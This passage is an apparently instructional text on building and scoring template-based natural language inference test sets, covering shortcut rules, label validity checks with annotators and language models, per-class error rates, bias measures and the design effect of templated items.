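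The design also tests whether noun order could explain the results. A model that answered entailment when the woman and the man appear in the same order in both sentences, and contradiction when they swap places, would score 100% on the "same" type and 0% on the other two. InferSent's results were very different. Word order may still have had a small effect. On the "not" type, InferSent labelled contradictions as entailment more often than it labelled true entailments that way, and the contradictions are the items that keep the original order. Dasgupta and colleagues offer this explanation only as a suggestion.

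### What a missing class hides

The comparatives have no neutral class, so it is unclear which overlap rule a model follows. Dasgupta and colleagues describe overlap as a sign of entailment in their 2018 paper, but as a sign of either entailment or neutral in a longer version, *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019). A model could have learned either rule from SNLI, where the 1,000 highest-overlap pairs are 50.8% entailment and 40.7% neutral.

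Neutral items with high overlap would help to decide. Take the premise "The woman is not more cheerful than the man" and the hypothesis "The man is more cheerful than the woman." All of the hypothesis's words are in the premise, but the two people might be equally cheerful, so the strict label is neutral. A model that treats overlap as entailment would get this wrong, while one that only avoids contradiction might get it right. (Many people would probably read the premise as implying the hypothesis, so the item would need checking before use.)

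In the doctor family, dropping "hope" leaves four classes with two labels. A model could then get everything right by counting "not" and "fail" as one negative word each, and answering contradiction for one and entailment for none or two. The same model would answer that a doctor who hoped to reach the office did reach it, and the test would not detect this error.

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, found language models making this kind of leap from an unfinished action to a finished one. "The athletes were running" entails that they ran, but "the carpenter was building a gazebo" doesn't entail that the carpenter built one. They made 400 items from 100 verbs of each sort, with and without an interruption, and tested seven open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. They prompted the models to judge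 strictly by the text.

| What the premise describes | Hypothesis | Label | Accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes in the middle of a run | The athletes ran on the track. | Entailment | 97–100% |
| The same run, interrupted by hail | The athletes ran on the track. | Entailment | 85–98% |
| A carpenter at work on a gazebo | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Neutral | 0–47% |
| The same work, cut short when a storm wrecks the unfinished frame | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Contradiction | 3–47% |

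Six of the seven models scored 6% or less on the neutral class, nearly always because they predicted entailment, for example that someone who was building a gazebo built it. The simplest description of their behaviour is that they treat "was doing" as meaning "did". This gives the right answer for verbs such as "run", so on the entailment classes alone the models would seem to have mastered the past progressive.

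Omitting the entailment class would mislead in the opposite direction. When Ma and Miyao added the linguistic definitions to the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 47% to 89% on the neutral class but fell from 97% to 72% on the matching entailment class. A test with only neutral items would have shown the large improvement but not the drop in entailment accuracy.

Ma and Miyao's classes are not perfectly matched, because hypotheses like "The athletes ran on the track" are always entailed and ones like "The carpenter built a gazebo" never are. A model that saw only the hypothesis but could tell the two kinds of verb apart would therefore get both running classes and one of the building classes right, or 75%. This cue doesn't explain the failures, since a model that used it would have done better on the building items. However, a high score on this set would be weaker evidence that a model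 understands the sentences than a low score is that it doesn't.

Designers sometimes merge classes whose labels are hard to separate, as McCoy and colleagues did in HANS by combining neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment". This makes the labels more reliable, but the test set can no longer show whether a model distinguishes a hypothesis that is false given the premise from one that could be true or false.

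### A design procedure

The steps below are for a designer who suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut. They are in rough order, but a problem at one step often means going back to an earlier one.

1. Write down the suspected rule precisely enough to apply it to any item. "The model relies on word overlap" is too vague. "Answer entailment if every word of the hypothesis is in the premise" gives a definite prediction. She and colleagues wrote their rules as short programs, which forces this kind of precision.

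2. List the rival explanations and work out what each would answer on every planned class. The list should include giving one label every time, using a single word such as "not" or the main verb, and using sentence length. If two rivals agree on every class, either add a class on which they differ or accept that the test can't separate them.

3. Choose the feature that decides the label and change as little else as possible. In the doctor family this feature is the combination of verb and negation. If the change unavoidably brings something else with it, such as the two extra words in "did not", spread that side effect evenly over the labels.

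4. Fix the word lists before looking at any model's answers. Otherwise it is tempting to keep the words that produce failures, which inflates the error rate. The words should also be familiar to the model in the construction being tested. A model that has only met "believed" in sentences like "I believed the man" might fail on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" for lack of experience. McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction they needed.

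5. Keep the sentences plausible under every label. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* describes what happens otherwise. Its researchers made contradictions by turning SNLI hypotheses into the passive and swapping subject and object, which produced sentences like "A man is being worn by a hat." A hypothesis-only model labelled 95.98% of these correctly. When they swapped people's names instead, in data from another collection, the figure dropped to 15.94%. Part of that drop may come from the new collection, where 92% of the training pairs are neutral and a guess of "contradiction" would rarely pay off. But the remedy is sound, and McCoy and colleagues used a similar one: in their core vocabulary, every noun makes sense as the subject of every verb and as the object of every verb that takes one.

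6. Use several verbs and several wordings in each class. With one verb per class, a result about "hope" is easy to mistake for a result about neutral items. Verbs with the same signature can differ a lot. In Ross and Pavlick's data, the signature explained only about 11% of the variation in people's ratings, while the individual verb explained about 72%. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* also reports that models were inconsistent across items from a single template, and across templates that differed only slightly. For prompted models, the wording of the question needs varying too. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), one version of Gemma 4 scored anywhere from 50% to 100% depending on which of five forms the question took.

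7. Balance the classes. Each label should have the same number of items, and each choice of nouns should appear under every label. If doctors always succeed and lawyers always fail, the noun becomes a cue.

8. Train a hypothesis-only model on some of the items and test it on the rest. In a fully matched set with three labels it should score about one third. A clearly higher score means that the hypotheses differ between labels in some way the designer overlooked. This check is especially important if a language model drafted the wordings. Proebsting and Poliak found that ten words were enough to label more than 60% of model-written hypotheses correctly, whereas ten words barely helped on SNLI.

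9. Run the same check with only the premises. The doctor family passes the hypothesis-only check perfectly and fails this one completely: its hypothesis never changes, so a model could ignore it and still get all six classes right. Adding a second hypothesis, "The doctor did not reach the office", helps because it turns every entailment into a contradiction and the reverse. The best premise-only score then falls from 100% to 67%, and what remains above one half is due to "hope", which is neutral with either hypothesis.

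## Checking that the intended labels are correct

A template's labelling rule sets the label of every item in a class, so one mistake in the rule does far more damage than one careless crowd worker. Suppose a designer labels a class of 1,000 items neutral when readers would call them all contradictions. A model that agrees with readers on every item would score 0%, which would look just like a systematic failure of the model.

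Label validity is the degree to which the intended labels match the answers of competent readers who follow the same instructions. It is a property of the test set, not of any model, and it limits what can be concluded from a model's error rate. If the intended labels are wrong on a share b of the items in a class, and a model's answers differ from the intended labels on a share r, wrong labels can explain the difference on at most b of the items, so the model is wrong on at least r − b of them. For example, if r is 72% and b is 10%, the model is wrong on at least 62% of the items, but if both are 20%, it may not be wrong on any.

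Labels are most often wrong because it is unclear whether two sentences describe the same event, because a sentence suggests more than it strictly means, or because the template's label doesn't hold for some of the words that fill a slot.

### One event or two

The label of the two boat sentences depends on whether they describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues point out that a fixed rule produces odd labels either way. If a designer always assumes that two sentences describe the same event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". If the designer never assumes this, only sweeping general claims can contradict each other. Some entailments depend on the same choice. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

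Labels in SNLI and MNLI tend to be based on the assumption that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. SNLI's workers wrote captions for a single photo, and Williams and colleagues asked MNLI's workers for sentences about "the situation or event in the line". *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SNLI. The premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five workers chose contradiction. Without the assumption of a shared scene, the label would probably be neutral, because the sentences are about different things.

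Models trained on such labels also apply the assumption to tasks where it doesn't hold. Chen and colleagues collected 1,143 pairs of a factual claim and a Wikipedia sentence from a page about something else, and labelled 905 of them neutral. A T5 model fine-tuned on SNLI classified only 22% of the neutral pairs correctly, and one fine-tuned on MNLI 42%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, prompted with eight examples, classified 90% correctly. The researchers had picked pairs that another fine-tuned model, a version of RoBERTa, had labelled entailment or contradiction, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to T5 and the figures overstate how often fine-tuned models fail on irrelevant text in general.

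Chen and colleagues also tested whether the training labels caused some of the errors. They took a mixture of five training sets and removed the entailment and contradiction pairs whose sentences shared very few words, since those labels probably depended on assuming that both sentences described the same event. T5 then recognised 69% of neutral pairs, up from 54%. The labels therefore seem to cause part of the problem, though T5 still misclassified 31% of neutral pairs.

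### Simple Pair, a test set with only neutral labels

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple but Challenging*, ran into this difficulty with a template set called Simple Pair. They wanted sentences so simple that no one could blame a failure on complexity. One template produces sentences like "The apple is expensive", and another produces sentences with a subject, verb and object. Each hypothesis replaces at least one part of its premise, and half of the hypotheses are negated. No pair contains synonyms or antonyms. The first template gave 24,000 pairs and the second gave 32,000. A further set joins two simple sentences in the premise and attaches a subject to the wrong description in the hypothesis, with 16,000 pairs for each of four templates. The intended label for every pair in both sets is neutral.

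The base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, fine-tuned on either MNLI or SNLI, all scored above 83.9% on the ordinary test data. On Simple Pair, where guessing would give about 33%, they all scored below 28.3% on the simple sentences and below 35.4% on the conjunctions.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The apple is expensive. | The banana is expensive. | Contradiction |
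| The professor saw the dog. | The student saw the dog. | Contradiction |
| The apple is expensive and the orange is sweet. | The apple is sweet. | Entailment (BERT and RoBERTa) |
| The apple is expensive and the orange is sweet. | The apple is not sweet. | Contradiction (BERT and RoBERTa) |

DeBERTa made a different error on the conjunctions, labelling many of them contradictions, as it had done with the simple sentences.

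Luo and colleagues suspected that the models were treating the premise and hypothesis as descriptions of the same event, so they added a control. They kept the premise "The apple is expensive" and compared two longer hypotheses, "The apple is expensive and the orange is juicy", which repeats the premise, and "The banana is sweet and the orange is juicy", which doesn't. Both should be neutral, but the models did significantly better when the hypothesis contained the premise. That fits their suspicion, because a hypothesis that repeats the premise is clearly about the same event. But the result could also have a simpler explanation, since repeating the premise raises word overlap. High-overlap pairs in SNLI are rarely contradictions, so a model might just predict that label less often when many words match.

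To check the intended labels, Luo and colleagues also had five annotators label 200 pairs from Simple Pair, after showing them nine example pairs each from MNLI and SNLI. They mixed in a few obvious entailments and contradictions to catch careless work, and all five annotators labelled these correctly. The majority label was most often neutral, but for some pairs it was entailment or contradiction. Luo and colleagues judge these pairs too few to explain the models' low accuracy.

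The models may be unable to recognize that the price of an apple doesn't determine the price of a banana, and the human check supports this reading. Alternatively, they may be following the convention used to label their training data. If "The professor saw the dog" and "The student saw the dog" are captions for the same photo, contradiction is a sensible answer, and all five SNLI workers gave the same kind of answer about the race car.

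The convention explains the professor example better than the fruit example. An apple and a banana in the same photo can both be expensive, so the sentences conflict only if they describe the same piece of fruit. A model that answers contradiction here may have learned a cruder rule, such as "a new subject means contradiction". The convention also does not explain BERT's and RoBERTa's errors on conjunctions. If the apple is expensive and the orange is sweet, nothing follows about whether the apple is sweet, whether or not the sentences describe the same event. Those errors are better evidence of a model failure than the errors on simple sentences, which are probably at least partly due to the convention.

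Retraining doesn't settle the question, because it could teach a model a new labelling convention as easily as a missing skill. Luo and colleagues added 6,000 examples in the style of Simple Pair, with balanced labels, to the training data. The models then scored close to 100% on Simple Pair and did about as well as before on MNLI and SNLI. The researchers also built a harder set from real MNLI and SNLI sentences. Retraining raised accuracy by up to 56.9 points on its conjunctions, but three of the retrained models got worse on randomly paired sentences, which depend more on the one-event assumption. Luo and colleagues suspect that the bias towards assuming one event survived the retraining.

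Every label in Simple Pair is neutral, so a model that answered neutral to everything would score 100%. Simple Pair therefore can't show whether a model would recognise a contradiction or entailment between sentences this simple. Matched classes that spell out the scene would be more informative. Take the hypothesis "The banana is expensive" and a premise that begins "There is an apple and a banana in the bowl". The label is entailment if the premise continues "and both are expensive", contradiction if it continues "and only the apple is expensive", and neutral if it continues "and the apple is expensive". The neutral label holds even for a reader who assumes both sentences describe the same scene, though some readers would take the premise as a hint that the banana is cheap.

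### Strict and conversational meaning

Linguists call such a hint an implicature, something a speaker suggests without strictly saying it. Someone who hears that Jo ate some of the cake will usually conclude that Jo didn't eat all of it. But the speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction, so on a strict reading the conclusion doesn't follow.

Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* by giving each item two labels. Their template set, IMPPRES, has more than 25,000 pairs. The table shows the labels when the two sentences differ only in using "some" or "all".

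| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict label | Conversational label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | Neutral | Entailment |
| not all | some | Neutral | Entailment |
| some | all | Neutral | Contradiction |
| not all | none | Neutral | Contradiction |
| all | some | Entailment | Contradiction |
| none | not all | Entailment | Contradiction |

Six other kinds of pair, such as "all" with "none", are contradictions on either reading and serve as controls. A model that fails them hasn't learned what the words mean, so its answers to the other pairs can't show which reading it follows. Of the three models that Jeretič and colleagues trained on MNLI, only BERT passed all the controls.

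On the six kinds of pair in the table, BERT's accuracy was 55% under the conversational labels and 36% under the strict ones, and the remaining 9% of its answers fitted neither. A designer who used only the strict labels would have concluded that BERT barely understands "some" and "all". Accepting either label raises its accuracy to 91%, but this standard is generous. The two labels differ in every row, so a model that guessed at random would have two chances in three of being right. BERT also didn't stick to one reading, answering conversationally more often when "some" was in the premise than when it was in the hypothesis.

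A test with two answer keys can still expose real errors. BERT treated pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent" as synonyms and answered entailment in both directions. Entailment from "good" to "excellent" is wrong under both keys, because something can be good without being excellent. Numbers allow more readings, since "two" can mean "at least two", "at least two" with a suggestion of no more than two, or "exactly two". BERT's answers did not consistently fit any of these.

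We also can't use a training convention to decide whether "some" implies "not all", the way we can with the professor and the dog. Three experts searched 200 MNLI pairs for implicatures and found only three that at least two of them agreed on, none of which involved "some" and "not all". The designer has to choose which reading the test requires, and should state that choice in the prompt when testing a language model.

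For a strict test, *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) offers a practical way to choose between entailment and neutral. Two annotators imagined a speaker who had just stated the premise. If the speaker could still deny the hypothesis, or could assert it without sounding redundant, the annotators labelled the pair neutral. For example, after saying "She didn't promise to help him", a speaker can add "She promised not to help him" or deny it, so the pair is neutral. By the same method, a hypothesis with "not all" is neutral when the premise has "some".

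### Words that break the rule

A rule that suits a pattern in general can still give the wrong label for particular words, as when "met" is included in a list of verbs for subject-object swaps. Words with several meanings are a common cause. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, wrote a program to find words that reverse the direction of an inference, such as "not", "few" and "little". The program wrongly flagged "little" in "People hiding in bushes to scare little children", where the word only describes size. In a hand check of 300 sentences, 10 of the program's 21 mistakes were cases where it found a reversal that wasn't there.

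Readers' background knowledge can also interfere with label checks. A template might pair "The student hoped that Paris was in France" with "Paris was in France" and label it neutral, because hoping doesn't make something true. Readers will answer that it is true anyway. Both people and BERT tended toward this kind of answer in the study by Ross and Pavlick. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) suggests that natural-sounding statements make the bias worse, because people judge whether the statement is true and pay less attention to the verb. Random fillers avoid that problem but can produce sentences so odd that readers struggle to picture them, such as Jeretič and colleagues' example "Sabrina only reveals this pasta."

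### Checking the labels with people

The number of items to check depends on the kind of mistake the designer is looking for. If a share e of a class has wrong labels and people check n random items from it, the chance that the sample contains no wrong label is (1 − e)ⁿ. Five items are enough to notice a rule that fails half of the time, since the chance of missing it is only 3%. But if a few bad words make 5% of the labels wrong, a sample of five misses them all 77% of the time, and a sample of 50 still misses them 8% of the time. A more efficient way to find bad words is to choose the sample so that every word in every list, especially every verb, appears at least once.

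Several people should judge each item without seeing the intended label or any model's answer. They also need the same instructions as the model. If the model is told to use strict logic and the annotators are asked only "does this follow?", their disagreement may come from the difference in instructions.

The usual measure of agreement among several annotators is Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

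where A is the average share of pairs of annotators who agree on an item, and C is the agreement we would expect if they chose labels at random with the same overall frequencies. C is the sum of the squared frequencies of the labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. On SNLI, Bowman and colleagues report 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Chen and colleagues reached 0.83 on a sample of their claims after writing explicit rules for uncertain reference and adding a fourth label, "ambiguous", although their annotators were the researchers themselves.

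Kappa is misleading when a designer computes it for a single template class. Suppose five people label 50 neutral items. They all choose neutral on 40 items, and on each of the other 10 one person chooses entailment. The five people on such an item form ten pairs, six of which agree, so the observed agreement A is (40 × 1 + 10 × 0.6) / 50 = 0.92. But 96% of all the votes are neutral, so the chance agreement C is 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.923, and kappa is about −0.04. Such a low value would normally indicate poor labels, yet at least four of the five people chose neutral on every item. Designers should therefore compute kappa over entailment, neutral and contradiction items together, and report plain percentages for each class.

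The designer also has to decide how to handle split votes. SNLI and MNLI use the majority label and leave out the few checked items without one, so a three-to-two vote counts the same as a unanimous one. In a template set, the pattern of the splits is more useful than the majority label. If annotators disagree mainly on items with one verb, the designer can drop that verb. If they disagree throughout the class, the labeling rule itself is in doubt, and the class needs clearer wording or two answer keys, as in IMPPRES. The designer should make this decision before anyone looks at the models' results.

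A majority vote doesn't guarantee the right label. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this method "entailment by democracy", which is reasonable for studying how people use language but not for testing strict logic. Even for a strict test, human answers help to show whether the task is clear. *Exploring Transitivity* had three people rate each pair on a five-point scale and counted 4 or 5 as entailment. The raters were almost perfect on one type of inference where the models scored well below chance, so a confusing label can't explain that failure.

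### When people continue to disagree

More annotators won't always produce a clear answer. Neutral labels cause the most trouble, partly because they cover several situations. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) lists unrelated sentences, hypotheses that are more specific than the premise, and inferences blocked only by the conversational context. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) adds that an annotator may choose neutral because there is no strong reason to choose another label, or because there are strong reasons for both entailment and contradiction. Giving each kind of neutral pair its own template class is safer, since a result for unrelated sentences may not hold for the other kinds.

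For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people relabel 225 SNLI items originally labeled neutral. All five agreed on only 105 items, and the majority changed 31 of the 225 to entailment. The annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed, averaging 4.7 on a six-point scale for items that split three to two, compared with 5.4 for unanimous items. The relabeling results don't estimate how many SNLI labels are wrong, because the researchers chose items so that a third would become entailments and a third contradictions once a photo replaced the caption.

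Choi found that logical words such as "not" and "most" explain little of the disagreement between annotators. Across 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items with 100 labels each, sorting the hypotheses by whether such words reverse or block inferences explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in disagreement. One of the most divided items has no word that reverses or blocks inferences. Its premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and its hypothesis is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". It received 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction. All of the items had already split earlier annotators three to two, so the result may not hold for NLI data in general. Still, it suggests that designers can test negation and quantifiers without causing unusual disagreement, provided that the rest of the sentence is plain.

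Doubtful labels matter more for stronger models, because once a model makes few real errors, such labels can account for most of the errors that remain. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's MNLI predictions, concentrating on those counted as wrong. Every item they examined left some room for interpretation, and most of the apparent errors were on questions where people may also disagree.

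### Language models as validators

Paying people to check labels is slow, so designers may want to use a language model instead. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on a different task, judging which of two nearly identical sentences is more grammatically acceptable. Their English data were 348 pairs from BLiMP, a template-based benchmark, with about 20 human judgements for each pair. On 19 pairs, at least half the judges rejected the intended answer.

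When Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna had to choose the better sentence, they caught between 9% and 20% of the pairs that people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. The models still agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of all pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Their agreement could be this high because people accepted the intended answer on 329 of the 348 pairs. A validator that approved every label would also agree with them about 95% of the time, but it would catch no bad labels.

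The English estimates are imprecise because only 19 pairs were rejected. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models came closer to matching a single judge, catching 38% to 46% of the rejected pairs while the judge caught 50%. When asked to rate each sentence separately, the models caught more bad labels in both languages but also flagged many good ones.

Those false alarms tended to fall on pairs that were harder for the tested models. Tang and Qu tested ten open models of up to 9 billion parameters on the English and French pairs that people accepted. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs that Gemini's ratings had flagged than on the rest. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number at random made no difference. A Dutch replication showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain of 1.6 points. This is probably because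 the validators and the tested models learned from similar text, so the same sentences are unusual for both, though Tang and Qu didn't test this directly.

The study concerns acceptability, not NLI, so its percentages don't apply to entailment labels. But a similar risk arises whenever the validator shares the bias being tested. A model that learned from SNLI to assume that both sentences describe the same event would reject the neutral label for the professor and the dog, and deleting the items it rejected would remove the ones that expose the failures Simple Pair was built to find. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to human judges instead of deleting them. The items a model accepts need human checks too, since most of the bad English labels were on accepted items.

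## Computing error rates for each class

Once a model has labelled a template set, the designer counts its answers class by class. The resulting confusion table has a row for each class and a column for each possible answer, and each cell holds the number of items in that class that received that answer. The error rate of a template class is the share of its items on which the model did not give the intended label:

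error rate = 1 − (items given the intended label) / (all items in the class)

The error rate doesn't show which wrong label the model gave, so the table has to record that too. For example, "The doctor did not fail to reach the office" entails that the doctor reached it. A model that labels every such item a contradiction has an error rate of 100%, and so does a model that labels every one neutral. The first result suggests that the model treats "fail" or "not" as a sign of a false hypothesis, while the second suggests that it infers nothing from the double negative.

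### Six classes of 200 items

This example uses invented figures for a model that labels items in the doctor family by the verb alone. Each of the six template classes has 200 items.

| "The doctor …" | Intended label | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| managed to reach the office | Entailment | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| hoped to reach the office | Neutral | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
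| failed to reach the office | Contradiction | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| did not manage to reach the office | Contradiction | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| did not hope to reach the office | Neutral | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| did not fail to reach the office | Entailment | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100% |

The model is right on 800 of 1,200 items, or about 67%. Many papers also report results by label class, which here means adding the two rows that share an intended label.

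| Intended label | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 200 | 0 | 200 | 50% |
| Neutral | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Contradiction | 200 | 0 | 200 | 50% |

A model that recognised neutral items perfectly and guessed at random between entailment and contradiction would produce nearly the same smaller table. Its errors would be spread over four template classes, at a rate of about 50% in each, while the verb-only model has an error rate of 0% in two classes and 100% in the other two. Only the error rates by template class distinguish a model that guesses from one that follows a definite wrong rule.

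Averages over real templates can be just as uninformative. HANS has five templates on which the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, and McCoy and colleagues report BERT accuracies of 0%, 0%, 18%, 25% and 39% on them. The mean, about 16%, is close to only one of these accuracies.

### Averaging and merging labels

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the accuracies on the three label classes:

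balanced accuracy = (a_E + a_N + a_C) / 3

A model that always gives the same label has a balanced accuracy of exactly one third, however the labels are distributed. Its ordinary accuracy would be 70% on a set where 70% of the items have that label. In the six-class example the labels are balanced, so both measures give 67% and neither shows that the model fails on two templates. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each label, so it needs items of every label and cannot be used on a set like Simple Pair, where every item is neutral.

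The choice of weights can change which model scores higher. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* asks yes/no questions about valid and invalid inferences, each in a plain and a negated form, and has far more valid inferences than invalid ones. Gemma 4 12B leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 76.4% to 75.1% when every answer counts equally, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads by 69.2% to 67.9% when the four kinds of question count equally. Neither weighting is wrong, but readers need to know which one was used.

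Designers who merge neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment" also have to decide when to merge. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25. If the designer picks the top label and then merges, the answer is entailment. If the designer first adds the probabilities of neutral and contradiction, the answer is non-entailment, by 0.60 to 0.40. The two methods can disagree only when no label has more than half of the probability. McCoy and colleagues picked the top label first and found that adding the scores made little difference, because their models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label. Other models may not do this, so the comparison is worth repeating for each one. If a prompted model returns only a word, the designer can only merge afterwards.

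The designer can also merge the labels in the training data. When McCoy and colleagues did this, BERT's accuracy on the five templates above was 4%, versus 16% when they merged the labels after training. They consider the results similar overall, and the gap is small compared with the variation between training runs.

Merging neutral and contradiction into non-entailment changes the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that picks one of three labels at random is right on a third of the entailment items and two thirds of the non-entailment items. The average of the two is 50%, but 60% on non-entailment alone is worse than guessing. A model that answers neutral whenever it is unsure will also score well on non-entailment without having ruled out entailment.

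### Measures of a preferred answer

Answer bias inflates the accuracy on one label and lowers it on the others. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* measures it as a difference between two accuracies:

bias = accuracy where "yes" is right − accuracy where "no" is right

A model that always predicts "yes" has a bias of +1, one that always predicts "no" has −1, and one that picks between them with equal probability has about 0. For NLI with merged labels, "entailment" replaces "yes". The benchmark's main summary is the competence floor, which is the lower of the two accuracies. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, a random guesser about 0.5, and a perfect model 1. The floor equals the mean of the two accuracies minus half the absolute value of the bias, so it penalizes a model for favoring one answer.

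Signal detection theory offers another way to separate a preference from an ability. It assumes that each item gives the model some amount of evidence for entailment, with bell-shaped noise, and that the model answers entailment whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Let H be the share of entailment items that the model labels entailment, F the share of non-entailment items that it labels entailment, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

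sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of item. The criterion is the position of the cut-off, and a negative value means the model is biased towards predicting entailment. The next table gives both measures for four invented models.

| Model | Accuracy, entailment | Accuracy, non-entailment | Bias | Floor | d′ | c |
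|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers entailment | 100% | 0% | +1.00 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Leans towards entailment | 95% | 45% | +0.50 | 0.45 | 1.52 | −0.89 |
| Uses the verb alone, on the six classes | 50% | 75% | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.34 |

The model that leans toward entailment gives that answer on 95% of the items where it is correct and 55% of the items where it is incorrect. This difference shows that its answers depend on the sentences, but its floor, the lower of its two class accuracies, is 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A floor below 0.5 therefore shows that a model is unreliable on one of the labels, not that it has no ability.

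The verb-only model shows a weakness of the bias measure. It answers entailment 400 times, and there are exactly 400 entailment items, so it has no overall preference for either answer. Its bias is still −0.25, because it makes 200 errors in each group, which is half of the 400 entailment items but a quarter of the 800 others. Its d′ of 0.67 is also misleading, because it suggests a weak and noisy ability when the model is perfectly consistent within every template class. These measures work best when the classes are similar in size and difficulty, and they don't replace the rates for each template.

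Signal detection also has trouble with the extreme results that template tests often produce, because z is infinite at a rate of 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to add half an item to each count and one item to each total, so that 200 out of 200 becomes 200.5 out of 201. But this makes d′ depend on the size of the test set. A perfect model would have a d′ of 5.2 on a set with 100 items of each kind and 6.6 on a set with 1,000 of each.

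### Centred accuracy

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis try to remove a constant preference before scoring. For each label, they compute the model's average score over all items and subtract it from that label's score on each item. The highest remaining score decides the answer:

centred score of label k on item i = s_ik − (average of s_k over all items)

If a model's scores for contradiction are always three points too high, centring subtracts those three points from every score for that class. It requires no correct labels. Deleting the nouns from MNLI lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 28.2 points without centring and by 20.9 points with it.

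If one label is correct for every item, it should score high on all of them, but the subtraction removes that advantage too. Here are invented scores for four items that are all neutral.

| Item | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Answer | Centred scores (E, N, C) | Centred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | Neutral | −1, +1, −1 | Neutral |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | Neutral | +1, 0, 0 | Entailment |
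| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | Neutral | −1, −1, +2 | Contradiction |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | Neutral | +1, 0, −1 | Entailment |
| Average | 2 | 7 | 1 | | | |

The model is right on every item by a wide margin, but centring cuts its accuracy from 100% to 25%. Centring lowers a perfect model's accuracy on any all-neutral set. Each label's centred scores average zero, so neutral can't score higher than entailment on some items unless it scores lower on others. The new errors come from small differences between items that never affected the model's original answers.

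Centring is therefore unsuitable for a single template class, or for a set like Simple Pair. It makes sense on a balanced set, where an unbiased model should not favour any label. If the classes are matched, a designer can compute the averages over all of them and apply the same correction to each. A designer can also estimate the model's label bias from an input with no content, a method that *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* traces to research from 2021. Neither method would help with the verb-only model, which already predicts each label 400 times.

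### How many items a template is worth

For n independent items and an error rate r, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. With 1,000 items and an error rate of 10%, the interval is 10% plus or minus 1.9 points.

That interval suits a claim about one template with its word lists, if the designer drew the 1,000 items at random from all the permitted combinations. If the designer tested every combination, there is no sampling error. Usually, though, the claim is about a construction, such as "the model fails on subject-object swaps". The interval does not suit that claim because the items share a sentence pattern and so are not independent. A model that fails on one will probably fail on the next. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes two template-based grammar tests,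 BLiMP and Zorro, on the grounds that templates make it easy to generate many examples, but all of them have essentially the same structure.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost of such similarity, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two items from the same template. ρ is 0 when results from one template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 when all the items from a template succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.9 = 900.1, so the 1,000 items carry as much information as about 1.1 independent items.

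Adding items to a template soon stops helping. However large m becomes, the template provides no more information than 1/ρ independent items, which is 10 even at a modest correlation of 0.1. To learn about a construction, a designer should write more templates for it, with different verbs and wordings, before generating more items from each.

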